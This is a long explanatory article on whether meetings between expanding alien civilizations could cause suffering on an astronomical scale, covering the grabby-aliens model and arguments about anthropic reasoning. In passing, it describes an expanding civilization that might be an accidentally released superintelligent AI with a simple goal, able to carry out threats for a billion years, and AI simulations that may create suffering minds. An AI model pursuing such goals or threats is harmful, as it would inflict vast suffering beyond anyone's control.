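# Conflict with alien civilizations as a source of large-scale suffering

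## The argument and the terms it uses

Conflict with alien civilizations is one of several ways that writers on the far future think suffering could grow far beyond anything in Earth's history. They imagine a civilization that began on Earth spreading from galaxy to galaxy for hundreds of millions of years, until its territory meets that of another civilization that arose independently and has been doing the same. By then, each holds many thousands of galaxies. The two might trade, ignore each other, or fight, or one might threaten to do something terrible unless the other gives way. Nobody has observed a civilization that began anywhere but Earth, so all estimates of how likely such a meeting is, and how badly it would go, come from models and arguments.

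An *expanding civilization* spreads through space at a large fraction of light speed and keeps the territory it takes. It may be run by living beings or by machines. Its *frontier* is the outer edge of the volume it holds, and *contact* is the moment when the frontiers of two expanding civilizations touch. A *quiet civilization* does not expand, does not last, or does not visibly change the space it holds. The galaxy could be full of quiet civilizations without anyone on Earth knowing.

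The speed of light makes communication between neighbours of this kind very slow. In a 2018 essay for Nautilus, the philosopher Émile P. Torres (then writing as Phil Torres) considered a relatively close planet, 20.4 light years away. A message sent in 2018 would arrive in 2038, a ship travelling at a quarter of light speed would arrive around 2098, and news of its safe landing would reach Earth around 2118. The Andromeda galaxy is 2.5 million light years away, and a region containing several thousand large galaxies is about a hundred million light years across. Someone at the frontier of such a region who asked the home planet for instructions would wait about a hundred million years for an answer. Each side therefore either settles its policy long before contact or leaves it to whoever is at the frontier.

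The other physical limit is the expansion of space. Because this expansion is accelerating, light that leaves Earth today will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. The region within that distance is called the *affectable universe*, and it contains everything that anything sent from Earth now could ever reach. Its radius is about 16.5 billion light years, compared with about 46.5 billion for the observable universe, so it has roughly 4.5% of the observable universe's volume. The region shrinks over time, so anything sent later could reach less of the universe. An alien civilization that starts outside this region may still meet Earth's descendants, because both civilizations can expand, if its territory extends into space that Earth's descendants could occupy.

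### Suffering risks and their kinds

A *suffering risk*, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond all that has occurred on Earth so far. *Why s-risks are the worst existential risks*, a 2017 talk, sets the threshold at the total suffering in Earth's history to date. Baumann's *A typology of s-risks* (2018) requires several orders of magnitude more than current suffering. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by Althaus and Gloor of the Center on Long-Term Risk, uses the phrase "cosmically significant amounts" and measures significance against the future suffering that people should expect and could influence. Under that definition, unlike one based on Earth's past, the worse one expects the future to be anyway, the larger a war must be to count. Baumann says that even factory farming falls short of an s-risk, although about 70 billion land animals a year were being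 killed for meat by 2020, according to the Center's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*.

S-risks overlap with existential risks, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as outcomes that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The 2017 talk treats s-risks as a subclass of existential risks. Althaus and Gloor disagree, giving the example of a future with 10^35 happy individuals to which some event adds 10^25 unhappy ones. This would cause enormous suffering but lose very little potential. Conflict at a frontier could easily have the same result. If the fighting stayed within a thin region between two otherwise flourishing civilizations, most of what either side valued would survive, but the region could still contain more misery than all of Earth's past.

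Baumann sorts s-risks by how they come about:

- *Incidental* s-risks arise when someone pursues a goal by efficient means that happen to cause suffering, as factory farming does on a smaller scale.
- *Agential* s-risks arise when someone intends harm, out of sadism, hatred or vengefulness, or in the course of an escalating conflict.
- *Natural* s-risks involve no powerful agent at all. Wild-animal suffering on a great many planets would be one.

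He thinks the natural kind the least worrying, partly because nobody has seen any sign of alien life.

War and threats belong mainly to the agential kind, where Baumann places them. Combatants may suffer, conflict tends to feed the hatreds that make people cruel, and one side may threaten worst-case outcomes to make the other yield. Althaus and Gloor add that a compassionate side is vulnerable to extortion by a side that lacks compassion. The fit is imperfect, though, because someone who threatens harm to win a concession may have no desire to cause it and would rather never carry out the threat. Some of the damage could also be incidental. Baumann mentions that an advanced AI system might run many simulations to predict what other agents will do, which would be bad if the simulated minds can suffer. A civilization preparing to meet an unfamiliar one would have a clear reason to run such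 simulations.

### Six premises

The case for taking this risk seriously needs all of the following.

1. Earth's descendants expand across many galaxies.
2. Other expanding civilizations exist, or will exist, within reach.
3. The two meet.
4. Some of these meetings produce war or threats.
5. War or threats on that scale cause vast suffering.
6. Earth's choices change how much: both the choice to expand and the research that people do before the first launch.

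The first premise is a supposition, since the question is what would follow if expansion happened. The others need testing. The grabby-aliens model, a statistical model of when and where visibly expanding civilizations appear, comes first because it gives figures for premise 3, assuming premise 2 is true. Reasons to doubt premise 2 come next. The discussion of premise 4 covers whether conquest between galaxies would be worthwhile and why civilizations might fight or make threats even if it were not. Premise 5 depends on how conflict becomes suffering. For premise 6, the questions are how Earth's expansion would affect the total and what research before launch could accomplish.

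Premises 1 to 5 form a chain, so their probabilities multiply. If premise 1 holds and each of the next four has an even chance given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is about 6%. The even chances are only illustrative, and nobody has good numbers for all four. Althaus and Gloor defend concern about s-risks in general by arguing that, although each particular scenario may be improbable, there are many scenarios, and the chance that at least one comes true may be fairly high. That is a fair reason to work on s-risks as a class, but it doesn't support any particular chain, including this one.

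Premise 6, unlike the others, determines whether the risk gives anyone a reason to act. Baumann distinguishes s-risks that people could in principle influence from those they could not, such as suffering in an unreachable part of the universe, and he considers the second sort not worth any effort. A war between two alien civilizations beyond the affectable universe would be of the second sort, though he adds that some decision theories allow for influence even there, through correlated decisions. It is also unclear whether human influence would increase or reduce suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *S-risk impact distribution is double-tailed* argues that a human civilization able to cause vast suffering might also prevent it, by occupying space that a worse civilization would otherwise have taken.

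### Two neighbouring worries

War among humanity's own colonies is a separate problem. Colonies share an origin, and for a time they share a planet or a solar system, so their founders could agree on rules, or build the same rules into the machines they send, before distance makes agreement hard. The *Beginner's guide* warns that if settlement starts before humanity has done much moral reflection, astronomical distances could severely weaken any later coordination. Civilizations that arose independently never have that early period. They share no history or language, and at contact neither knows whether the other has kept its promises in the past. Colonial war could come far sooner, though, and it doesn't depend on aliens existing.

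The danger of signalling to aliens now is also different. People who worry about it imagine that a fairly nearby civilization learns of Earth from a radio message and acts on it while humanity is still on one planet. Humanity would be the victim of a far more powerful civilization, and the usual fear is extinction. An expanding civilization that takes every star system in its path would arrive whether or not anyone had sent a message. If the frontiers of two such civilizations met, both sides would be very powerful, and the suffering might fall mostly on beings that do not exist yet.

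### Torres's paper and the reply

The worry that settling space would multiply suffering is older than the debate about war. Brian Tomasik's essay *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, first written in 2011, lists ways this could happen even with humans in control, beginning with the spread of wild animals. Torres's *Space Colonization and Suffering Risks*, published in the journal *Futures* in 2018, added war as a cause. The paper was inspired by the political scientist Daniel Deudney's *Dark Skies*, then forthcoming. According to *Should We Boldly Go?*, a review of the book in Law & Liberty, Deudney expects expansion into space to produce a system without any higher authority, in which harming others is much easier than defending oneself.

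Torres was answering Bostrom, who had argued that delay in settling space forgoes astronomical numbers of worthwhile lives. Bostrom's rule for action, "maxipok", was to maximize the probability of an okay outcome. Torres preferred maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst case is least bad. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), a post on John Danaher's blog Philosophical Disquisitions, lays out the reasoning step by step. Thomas Hobbes held that people without a government fight over resources, out of fear for their safety, and for a reputation that deters attackers. He thought only a sovereign with a monopoly on force, which he called Leviathan, could stop them. Torres argued that nobody could build a Leviathan for space, because colonies would diverge into different species that cannot understand each other's motives, and distance would keep any central authority from responding in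 time. Since future weapons could also be devastating, Torres concluded that nobody could rule out a catastrophic war.

Torres argued that deterrence would not prevent conflict either. There might be billions of species, so a victim could not tell who had struck first, and a species that feared a future attack would have reason to strike early. The paper concluded that "every second of delayed colonization" is "immensely desirable".

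Danaher objected that, on the most charitable reading, Torres shows only that war cannot be excluded, not that it is likely. He also complained that the reasoning strings together many barely plausible steps and relies on the size of the catastrophe to make up for their weakness, and he asked how plausible a scenario has to be before it deserves a response. That complaint applies equally to the six premises above. He also doubted that isolated colonies would have a motive for war, since they share no resources, seldom communicate, and have little reason to care what neighbours 200 light years away are doing.

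The astronomer Milan Ćirković published the reply to Torres, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019). He agrees that s-risks should be part of any strategic discussion of humanity's cosmic future and calls Torres's paper the best of the case against colonization, but he rejects nearly everything else. He argues that aggression and territoriality come from natural selection, and that a civilization that has left biological evolution behind should lose them. He concedes that clashing goals and ideologies could cause conflict without that inheritance, but he wants Torres to prove that they would dominate. This is the weaker part of the reply, since even calm parties can fight if their aims are incompatible.

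Ćirković's argument is stronger on weapons and logistics. Torres had written of weapons that could destroy entire galaxies. Ćirković calculates that unbinding the stars of the Milky Way would take at least 6 × 10^50 joules, the energy from converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns, and that the destruction would take tens or hundreds of millions of years. Ordinary conquest looks hardly more practical. An attacker would have to send an expedition across interstellar distances, and the defenders would have an advantage of orders of magnitude in reconnaissance, supply and concentration of force. They could also wreck whatever the attacker came for, while billions of undefended stars lie elsewhere.

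In the Nautilus essay, Torres explicitly assumes that no other life can colonize the universe. Ćirković's reply, which argues for peace among human colonies, is strongest against a war between Earth and Mars and leaves the intergalactic case more open. He argues that defenders have the advantage except when there is a huge technological imbalance, which he says is possible in contact with extraterrestrials. He also criticizes Torres for treating Mars, nearby stars and other galaxies alike, since delays of minutes or decades are manageable and only delays of millennia or more bring some of the consequences Torres feared. Two civilizations that each hold thousands of galaxies would face delays of that length. He considers plunder pointless because there are undefended stars to take instead, but these may run out once frontiers meet.

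Ćirković then argues that the possibility of aliens weakens Torres's case against expansion. If humanity stays home, other species take the resources it gives up, and nothing guarantees that they would inflict less suffering on themselves and others than humans would. If Torres were right that expansion always leads to war, an Earth-bound humanity would be an easy target for the first aggressive faction to arrive.

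Later writers have made the suffering-focused case without accepting this. Kovic (2021) argues for governing colonization in advance to make it as safe as possible, but doubts that meaningful rules will come in time. *The Case Against The Stars* (2026), a book written during an internship at the Center for Reducing Suffering, recommends delaying irreversible steps, such as founding self-sufficient colonies able to expand further, until humanity can reliably prevent the suffering that might follow. Its chapter on extraterrestrials disputes the idea that humans could be relied on to reduce alien suffering by travelling to where it occurs.

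## How often expanding civilizations would meet: the grabby-aliens model

If Earth's descendants expand and other expanding civilizations exist, whether they meet depends on how far apart they begin, when they begin and how fast they spread. The best-known attempt to estimate these quantities is *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), by the economist Robin Hanson with Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson. It fits a simple model to three facts: humanity's date in the history of the universe, the timeline of life on Earth, and the absence of visible alien territory in the sky.

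In the grabby-aliens model, a civilization is *grabby* if it expands steadily, lasts, and visibly changes the space it takes. Grabby civilizations begin at random places, and the chance that one begins rises with the age of the universe. They all spread in every direction at the same speed, and only another grabby civilization can displace one. No new grabby civilization can begin inside territory that one already holds. The model has three unknown numbers: a constant that sets how often grabby civilizations begin, the speed at which they spread, and the exponent that sets how steeply the chance of a new one rises with time.

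### Hard steps and the power of time

The power comes from the physicist Brandon Carter's 1983 theory of how advanced life evolves. Life on a planet must pass through a series of stages in order, and some are *hard steps*, which would on average take much longer than the planet stays habitable. The origin of life may be one. Life on most planets never gets through all of them, and Carter's theory describes how the small chance of success depends on the time available.

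Take a planet that stays habitable for a time T, with a single hard step whose expected waiting time is a. The step is equally likely to happen at any moment, so the chance that it happens before time runs out is close to T/a. Now add a second hard step, with waiting time b, which can begin only after the first. If the first happens at time t, the second has only the remaining T − t. Summing over every possible t gives a chance of T²/(2ab). Each further step needs another sum over time, and each sum raises the power of T by one. For n hard steps,

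chance ≈ T^n / (n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ),

so the chance is proportional to T^n. The difficulty of the steps makes the chance smaller, but it doesn't change how the chance grows with time. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 2^6 = 64 times the chance.

Medical statisticians have used the same mathematics to model cancer since 1953. A cell must collect several mutations, six or seven for most human cancers, and the expected wait for each is far longer than a human life. The ages at which people get cancer follow a power law, as the model predicts. The power law also holds when a process includes other kinds of stage. A fixed delay only shortens T, and a stage that has only one chance to succeed multiplies the overall probability by a constant.

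If the power is high, humanity seems to have appeared oddly early. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them roughly two thousand times longer, and the power law makes advanced life far more likely on planets that stay habitable for very long. If planets around these long-lived stars are habitable, nearly all advanced life should appear long after now. Hanson and colleagues explain our early date by proposing that grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, so life that finds itself in empty space has to appear before then. Other researchers dispute whether our early date is evidence of aliens at all, which bears on whether expanding civilizations exist within reach.

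### Counting the steps on Earth

We can roughly estimate the number of hard steps, n, from Earth's history. On the rare planets where life completes every hard step within the window T, the steps are spread over time like n points placed uniformly at random in that window. The points divide the window into n + 1 gaps, including the time left at the end, and each gap has an average length of T/(n + 1). On these planets, an extremely hard step takes no longer on average than a moderately hard one, because we are counting only the planets where it happened quickly enough.

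Earth's window is about 5.4 billion years, of which about 1.1 billion remain before the planet becomes uninhabitable for complex life. If humanity's appearance completed the last step so far, the remaining time is the final gap, and setting 5.4/(n + 1) equal to 1.1 gives n = 3.9. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, and using that first gap instead gives n = 12.5. Estimates of the first gap run from 0.2 to 0.8 billion years, which would put n between 26 and about 6. Hanson and colleagues use six as a middle value and treat 3 to 12 as plausible.

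This is weak evidence, since each estimate uses a single gap and single gaps vary widely. With six steps, about a quarter of successful planets would have 1.1 billion years or more left over, and about 37% would have life within the first 0.4 billion, so six fits both facts well. With three steps, life would start that early on about a fifth of successful planets, and with twelve, only about 6% would have that much time left, so neither number can be ruled out. The steps may also not have been hard at all. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, notes that Mills and colleagues forcefully challenged the hard-steps idea in 2025, and he designed his own model to work without it.

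Hanson and colleagues then move from one planet to a galaxy-sized volume with stars of many ages. They assume that the chance of a grabby civilization beginning there by time t after the Big Bang is also proportional to t^n. This is usually within a factor of two of a more detailed calculation of star formation and planet lifetimes, but it is less accurate if humanity is one of the first grabby civilizations to begin. The results for late contact and very large territories come mostly from such cases, so they are less reliable.

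### Our date and the empty sky

To estimate how often grabby civilizations begin, the grabby-aliens model treats today, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, as an ordinary starting date for one. It assumes that humanity has some chance of becoming grabby within about ten million years, and that there is no reason to consider our place and time unusual for that. Humanity is therefore taken to be equally likely to hold any rank in the order of starting dates, from first to last. If grabby civilizations began much more often, they would have filled the universe long ago, and if they began much less often, nearly all of them would begin in the far future. For powers of three or more, the equal-rank assumption determines the rate to within about a factor of two.

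The estimate doesn't require humanity to become grabby. Hanson and colleagues compare it to standing on a strange planet and sensing that one could jump 1.3 metres high, which is evidence about the planet's gravity whether or not one jumps. But treating our date as a random draw is one of several possible rules for reasoning from one's own existence. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* works out the results under others.

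The model's estimate of expansion speed rests on the fact that we see no expanding civilizations. If a civilization began a billion light years away and spread at a tenth of the speed of light, its light would reach Earth after a billion years and its frontier after ten billion, so people on Earth could watch it coming for nine billion years. At 0.8 of the speed of light (0.8c), the frontier would arrive only 250 million years after the light. Slow expanders are therefore easy to see. Olson (2015), in *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations*, worked through 27 scenarios and found that, wherever any territory should be visible, the nearest would typically cover about 1% of the sky, give or take a factor of ten, which is roughly 2,000 times the area of the full Moon. Nobody has seen anything like it. Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilizations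 spread at more than half the speed of light, and that speeds below a third fit the empty sky very badly.

The astronomer David Kipping objected that nobody could design an experiment to refute the claim that aliens are too fast to see. Another astronomer, Avi Loeb, objected that such speeds need unrealistic amounts of energy and shielding. Hanson replied to both in *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He wrote that the high speed is an inference from data, that designs for 0.15c already look promising, and that these aliens would be millions to billions of years more advanced than us. He also expects people to find out how fast ships can go long before they see any aliens. His reply is fair, but the inference assumes that grabby civilizations exist and are common, and an empty sky fits just as well with there being none.

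The model's inference about expansion speed also depends on expanding civilizations being visible. The G-HAT survey looked for galaxies that turn much of their starlight into infrared waste heat and found no obvious case. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) accepts that loud galaxy-wide civilizations are rare or absent but doubts that expansion has to be loud. As Hanson and colleagues note, if aliens change their space only subtly, we can't infer their speed from the empty sky. In that case, astronomers might look for faint circular borders on the sky where alien territory ends.

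### What the simulations give

The four authors use these three numbers to run a simulation. They scatter up to 100 million candidate starting points at random through a box that represents a piece of the universe, and draw each one's date from the power law. Then they go through the candidates from earliest to latest and delete any that an earlier civilization's frontier would already have reached. The remaining candidates are the grabby civilizations. The simulation uses coordinates that stretch with space, so that galaxies keep the same positions, and converts the results to years at the end.

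"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that grabby civilizations now hold 40–50% of the universe (the body of the paper gives "a third to a half", averaged over starting dates). It also estimates that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that Earth's descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

The galaxy counts include every star cluster heavier than a million Suns, so most of the "galaxies" are dwarfs. By the paper's conversion, the Milky Way has as many stars as about a thousand average galaxies, so the range is equivalent to roughly 100 to 30,000 Milky Ways. If the territories were spheres, their radii would be about 230 million to 1.5 billion light years. Even the largest would take up less than 0.1% of the affectable universe. In this model, neighbours stop an expanding civilization long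 before the expansion of space would.

The time until a civilization meets its first neighbour varies much more than the headline ranges suggest. For a power of 6 and expansion at half the speed of light, the middle half of civilizations meet their first neighbour between 0.5 and 2.2 billion years after starting, and 1% do so within 19 million years. For a power of 12 and three-quarters of light speed, the middle half do so after 0.2 to 0.9 billion years. At half light speed, at least three-quarters of civilizations can already see a rival when they start, so the fact that we see none suggests that civilizations expand faster than that.

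The argument about suffering assumes that Earth's descendants will meet another civilization. In the grabby-aliens model, grabby civilizations normally do meet, because the simulated universe fills up until each has neighbours on every side. If other grabby civilizations exist at the density estimated in the model, a meeting is close to certain, provided Earth's descendants expand at all. If they stayed home, an expanding neighbour would still reach them, but it would take roughly twice as long, since two civilizations expanding at equal speed meet about halfway between their starting points.

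Any civilizations that grabby ones meet are unlikely to be quiet. Hanson and colleagues use a power of 6 and assume that quiet civilizations last a million years. On those assumptions, there must be more than 10,000 quiet civilizations for each grabby one before we should expect even one quiet civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy. To expect one active there now, the ratio must be more than ten million. Such high ratios would also mean that very few civilizations like ours ever become grabby, so Earth's expansion would be improbable. Loeb read this as a prediction that humanity's chance of becoming grabby is below one in 10,000. Hanson pointed out that if the galaxy has never had other civilizations, the ratio is probably below 10,000, and humanity's chance could be high.

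### Olson's earlier models

Its four authors call the grabby-aliens model a modest variation on models that the physicist S. Jay Olson had been building for several years. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson 2014) uses the mathematics of bubbles in a phase transition, such as steam forming in boiling water. Civilizations appear at random points, each grows as a sphere, and the spheres merge until they fill space. The fraction of the universe still empty at time t is e^(−X), where X is the expected number of civilizations whose frontiers would have reached a typical point by then if none blocked another.

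Olson assumed that civilizations appear at a rate proportional to the number of Earth-like planets between 4.5 and 6 billion years old, which he took from a model of star and planet formation, rather than at a rate that follows a power law. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (Olson 2016) then set the overall rate much as Hanson and colleagues later did, by supposing that humanity arrived at a typical time among civilizations like ours, or at most somewhat late.

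Without hard steps, and with planets that stop being suitable after 6 billion years, humanity's arrival date isn't surprisingly early even if no civilization expands. Olson's average arrival time in that case is about 15 billion years after the Big Bang, with a spread of 5 billion either way. Expanding civilizations are also rarer in his models. In a typical scenario, a sphere 5 billion light years in radius, with perhaps a hundred million large galaxies, produces only one in a billion years. Even after several billion years, they are sparser than at the sparse end of the grabby-aliens range. Neighbours are distant in both approaches, but how distant depends heavily on whether the steps were hard.

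Kipping's newer model assumes only a rate at which expansions start, a speed, and an earliest start date. He finds that if expansions could start from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and spread at only 0.1c, one galaxy in a million producing one would be enough to fill half the universe by now. Near light speed, one galaxy in a billion would be enough. The universe goes from nearly empty to nearly full over a small range of rates, so he thinks it would take some luck for it to be half full today, unless our own existence is biasing the sample. Because the model leaves out hard steps, it gives no reason from Earth's history to think that any expansion has started, though it still shows how easily a universe can fill.

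### How much warning a frontier would get

Grabby civilizations visibly change the space they occupy, so each side should see the other before they meet. How long before depends mostly on how fast they expand. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to detect alien technology, estimates that territories like Olson's are on the order of a billion light years away.

Suppose two civilizations a billion light years apart start expanding at the same moment, both at 0.8c. Treating space as static introduces an error of only a few per cent at this distance. Light from one civilization's first visible works and the other's frontier approach each other at 1.8c, so they meet after 1,000/1.8 = 556 million years. The two frontiers approach each other at 1.6c and meet after 1,000/1.6 = 625 million years. Each civilization therefore has 69 million years of warning at its frontier.

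| Speed of both frontiers | First light reaches our frontier (million years) | Contact (million years) | Warning (million years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 667 | 1,000 | 333 |
| 0.8c | 556 | 625 | 69 |
| 0.9c | 526 | 556 | 29 |
| 0.99c | 502.5 | 505 | 2.5 |

Our frontier has 69 million years of warning but can't use much of it to talk with the neighbour. When our frontier first sees the neighbour, the two frontiers are 111 million light years apart. A message sent then takes 62 million years to arrive and the answer takes another 7 million, leaving less than a million years before contact. Later exchanges are faster because the gap is smaller. Each side can watch the other more easily than it can question it. During the warning, our frontier sees the neighbour's entire 625-million-year history, starting with the launch, at nine times normal speed.

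Earth is no help at all. The light that alerted the frontier reaches Earth a billion years after launch, 375 million years after contact.

The warning is also shorter if a galaxy starts to look different only some time after the first ships arrive. Olson puts this delay at about ten million years. At 0.8c, it shortens the 69-million-year warning by 6 million years. At 0.99c, it eliminates the warning, and the frontiers touch before either side sees any sign of the other. Civilizations that expand without visibly changing their space would give no warning at any speed.

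A civilization that starts expanding after its neighbour has less room than it appears to have. Suppose a neighbour a billion light years away launched a billion years before us, so that its first light reaches Earth on the day our own ships leave. Its frontier has already covered 800 million of those light years, although we see only a small, new settlement. Our frontier will run into it after 125 million years, only 100 million light years from home. The title of Aaronson's plain-language account of the grabby-aliens argument, *Once we can see them, it's too late*, describes this case well.

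Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, derived how much space such a latecomer would keep. The two territories meet at a border that curves around the latecomer. With the example's numbers, his formula gives the latecomer about 11% of the volume it could have taken without a rival. Above roughly 0.75c, faster ships leave the latecomer worse off, because an equally fast neighbour has used its head start to take more. If the latecomer sees two neighbours in different parts of the sky, it may be hemmed in on all sides.

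### Assumptions that matter for conflict

All these models are meant to predict where civilizations are, and they mostly leave out conflict. Some of their simplifications would matter a lot if two expanding civilizations met.

One assumption is that all civilizations expand at the same speed. Olson justifies this by supposing that a civilization reaches the limits of technology soon after it becomes advanced, before its ships leave, so later arrivals can't be better equipped. He adds that no one need worry about a far more advanced species retaking settled space. If he is wrong, the older civilization in a meeting could be hundreds of millions of years ahead. Ćirković argued that defenders hold the advantage unless there is a huge technological imbalance, a possibility the equal-speed assumption leaves out. When Olson allowed different speeds in his first model, the fast expanders tended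 to end up with most of the universe even if they appeared less often than slow ones.

Another assumption is that frontiers stop when they touch. Hanson and colleagues need this only for their estimates of final territory. They write that grabby civilizations might fight over space or keep peaceful borders, and their estimate of the time until contact holds either way. Olson makes the stronger assumption that the first civilization to arrive in a galaxy owns all of it, and that neither side wants to share or fight. Because self-copying ships can fill a galaxy faster than they can cross to the next one, he expects a thin border with few shared galaxies. Whether that border would stay in place depends on whether either side could gain more from conquest than it would lose by fighting.

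Neighbouring civilizations would seldom be equal in size. In the simulations, the earliest civilizations hold the largest territories and later ones fill the gaps between them. A late civilization might face several larger neighbours at once, having met them at different times, and those neighbours could not consult each other quickly.

The models also differ on who would be at the frontier. Hanson and colleagues argue that expansion happens because nobody can coordinate well enough to stop it. Competing groups within a civilization spread wherever they can, and the fastest end up at the edge. A neighbour seeking a treaty would then have no single party to sign it with, and would be dealing with whichever groups had grabbed territory first. Olson suggests instead that an expanding civilization might be a single superintelligent AI with a simple goal, possibly released by accident. He thinks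 it would behave predictably enough for game theory to apply. An agent that predictable could keep a commitment for a billion years, and it could be just as reliable in carrying out a threat.

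## Whether other expanding civilizations exist within reach

The grabby-aliens model treats humanity as an ordinary young civilization among many, some of which expand. If no others expand, the model's estimates of distances and dates don't apply to our universe. Telescopes can't determine whether others expand, because an empty sky is consistent with both possibilities. Estimates therefore depend heavily on what people infer from the one civilization they know to exist, and there is no agreed way to make that inference. With the same model and the same starting beliefs, one inference rule gives a chance below 0.1% that we are alone in the observable universe, and another gives 85%.

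### What biology and astronomy suggest

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, asked how surprised we should be to see no other civilizations, without counting our own existence as evidence. The paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, is that so many stars ought to have produced many civilizations, yet we see no sign of any. The expectation of many civilizations usually comes from the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations in the Milky Way by multiplying seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form, the fraction of habitable planets where life begins, and how long a civilization stays detectable. People normally enter a single best guess for each factor, and Sandberg and colleagues argue that this creates the paradox.

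"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" has a toy example in which nine factors multiply to give the chance of a civilization arising at a given star. All we know about each factor is that it lies between 0 and 0.2. If we use the best guess of 0.1 for each, the chance per star is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 × 10^−44. But if we draw each factor at random from its range and repeat this many times, 21% of the galaxies are empty. This happens because several factors are small at once in some draws, which makes a civilization unlikely even among 100 billion stars.

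The most uncertain factor in the Drake equation, by far, is how often life begins. Sandberg and colleagues gave this rate a distribution with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. They centred it on one origin of life per habitable planet, a generous assumption that works against their argument that we may be alone. The resulting estimate of the number of detectable civilizations in the Milky Way has a mean of 27 million but a median of 0.32. They put the chance that we are alone at 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe.

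Accounting for the lack of evidence of aliens raises the second figure to between 39% and 85%. Finding no signals around a thousand nearby stars barely changes it. The 85% comes from the stronger observation that nobody has settled our part of the galaxy, even though settling all of it should take far less time than the galaxy has existed.

These figures count civilizations detectable now. The premise about neighbours concerns civilizations that expand, which are presumably fewer, but it also includes any that have yet to arise. The 38% also depends on a judgement about the origin of life. When Sandberg and colleagues instead mixed and matched other researchers' published estimates for each factor, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe was only 10%.

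### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Our existence shows that civilizations are possible. It is harder to say whether it also shows that they are common, because the members of any civilization will find that theirs exists, however rare civilizations are. Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), one should reason as if drawn at random from all possible observers. Under the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), one should reason as if drawn at random from the actual observers in some chosen group, called the *reference class*.

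Suppose we think two possible worlds are equally likely before considering our own place in them. Every civilization has the same population until it starts to expand, and we count only those early populations. In the sparse world, ten civilizations ever arise, and five are in our situation, meaning they live at about our date and see no other civilizations. In the crowded world, 1,000 civilizations arise and 100 are in our situation.

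SIA favours the crowded world by 100 to 5, the ratio of observers like us in the two worlds, which raises its probability from 50% to 95%. SSA weights each world by the share of its civilizations that are like ours. That share is a half in the sparse world and a tenth in the crowded one, so the probability of the crowded world falls from 50% to 17%.

Suppose that planets around long-lived stars can also support life. The sparse world gains 190 more civilizations, all in the far future. The crowded world gains none, because expanding civilizations take those planets before life there has evolved very far. Only 5 of the sparse world's 200 civilizations, or 2.5%, are then like ours, compared with 10% in the crowded world. Under SSA, the probability of the crowded world is now 80%. Under SIA, it is still 95%, because the number of observers like us hasn't changed in either world.

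SIA and SSA both have awkward consequences. Bostrom pointed out that SIA would make a philosopher nearly certain, without any experiment, of any theory that implies a trillion times more observers than its rival. SSA avoids this, but its answer depends on the reference class, and there is no agreed method for choosing one. Whoever does the calculation has to decide whether to count only people in young civilizations like ours or also the vastly greater numbers who might live in expanding ones.

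### Cook's calculation

Tristan Cook's 2022 report for the Center on Long-Term Risk is the most thorough comparison of the two rules. His model describes a possible universe with eight numbers. Four of them concern how hard it is for a civilization to evolve, including the number of hard steps and their average difficulty. Two more are the longest time that any planet stays habitable and how hostile the early universe was to life. The last two are the fraction of civilizations like ours that become grabby, which Cook assumes is at least 1%, and the speed at which they spread.

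Cook used three sets of starting beliefs, or priors, which differ in the expected number of hard steps. The "bullish" prior implies the fewest steps and the most civilizations, and the "bearish" prior implies the reverse. The "balanced" prior roughly matches the estimate by Sandberg and colleagues, but implies somewhat fewer civilizations.

He then updated on the fact that we live 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, on a planet that has been habitable for about 4.5 billion years and will remain so for about another billion. He ran the model separately with each of two further observations about aliens. The stronger is that no grabby civilization is visible from Earth. The weaker is only that we are not inside one's territory, which allows that astronomers may have overlooked something. He leans towards the stronger.

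For each possible universe, the model calculates how many civilizations would make all the same observations as us. That number is zero in universes where grabby civilizations would already be visible from everywhere, which rules out between 16% (bearish) and 44% (bullish) of the prior. Under SIA, Cook multiplies each universe's prior probability by the number of civilizations like ours. Under SSA, he also divides by the size of the reference class. With the stronger observation, the model gives the following probabilities that we are alone in the observable universe.

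| Rule | Bullish prior | Balanced prior | Bearish prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| SSA, counting civilizations that have not yet expanded | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| SSA, counting all observers | 68% | 89% | 95% |

SIA favours universes where life is easy enough to produce many civilizations, but not so easy that grabby ones would have filled the sky before our time. In the universe that fits best under SIA, about 7,000 grabby civilizations arise per volume the size of the observable universe and already hold 22% of space. Someone on Earth would have an even chance of seeing one within about 1.5 billion years. The same universe also fits best under SSA when the reference class is civilizations that have not yet expanded. SSA still makes it more likely that we are alone, because Cook's priors give a lot of weight to sparse universes, many of which fit moderately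 well.

Cook repeated the calculation with much flatter priors on all eight numbers, and again on the assumption that grabby civilizations simulate people like us in great numbers. The results were broadly the same both times, and the gap between the rules remained.

### Stars that outlive the Sun

Under SSA, the result depends on whether planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life. Red dwarfs, the smallest and most common stars, can last for up to about 20 trillion years. Their habitable planets would have to orbit very close to the star, where one side may always face it and flares may strip away the planet's protection. It is not known whether life could cope with these conditions.

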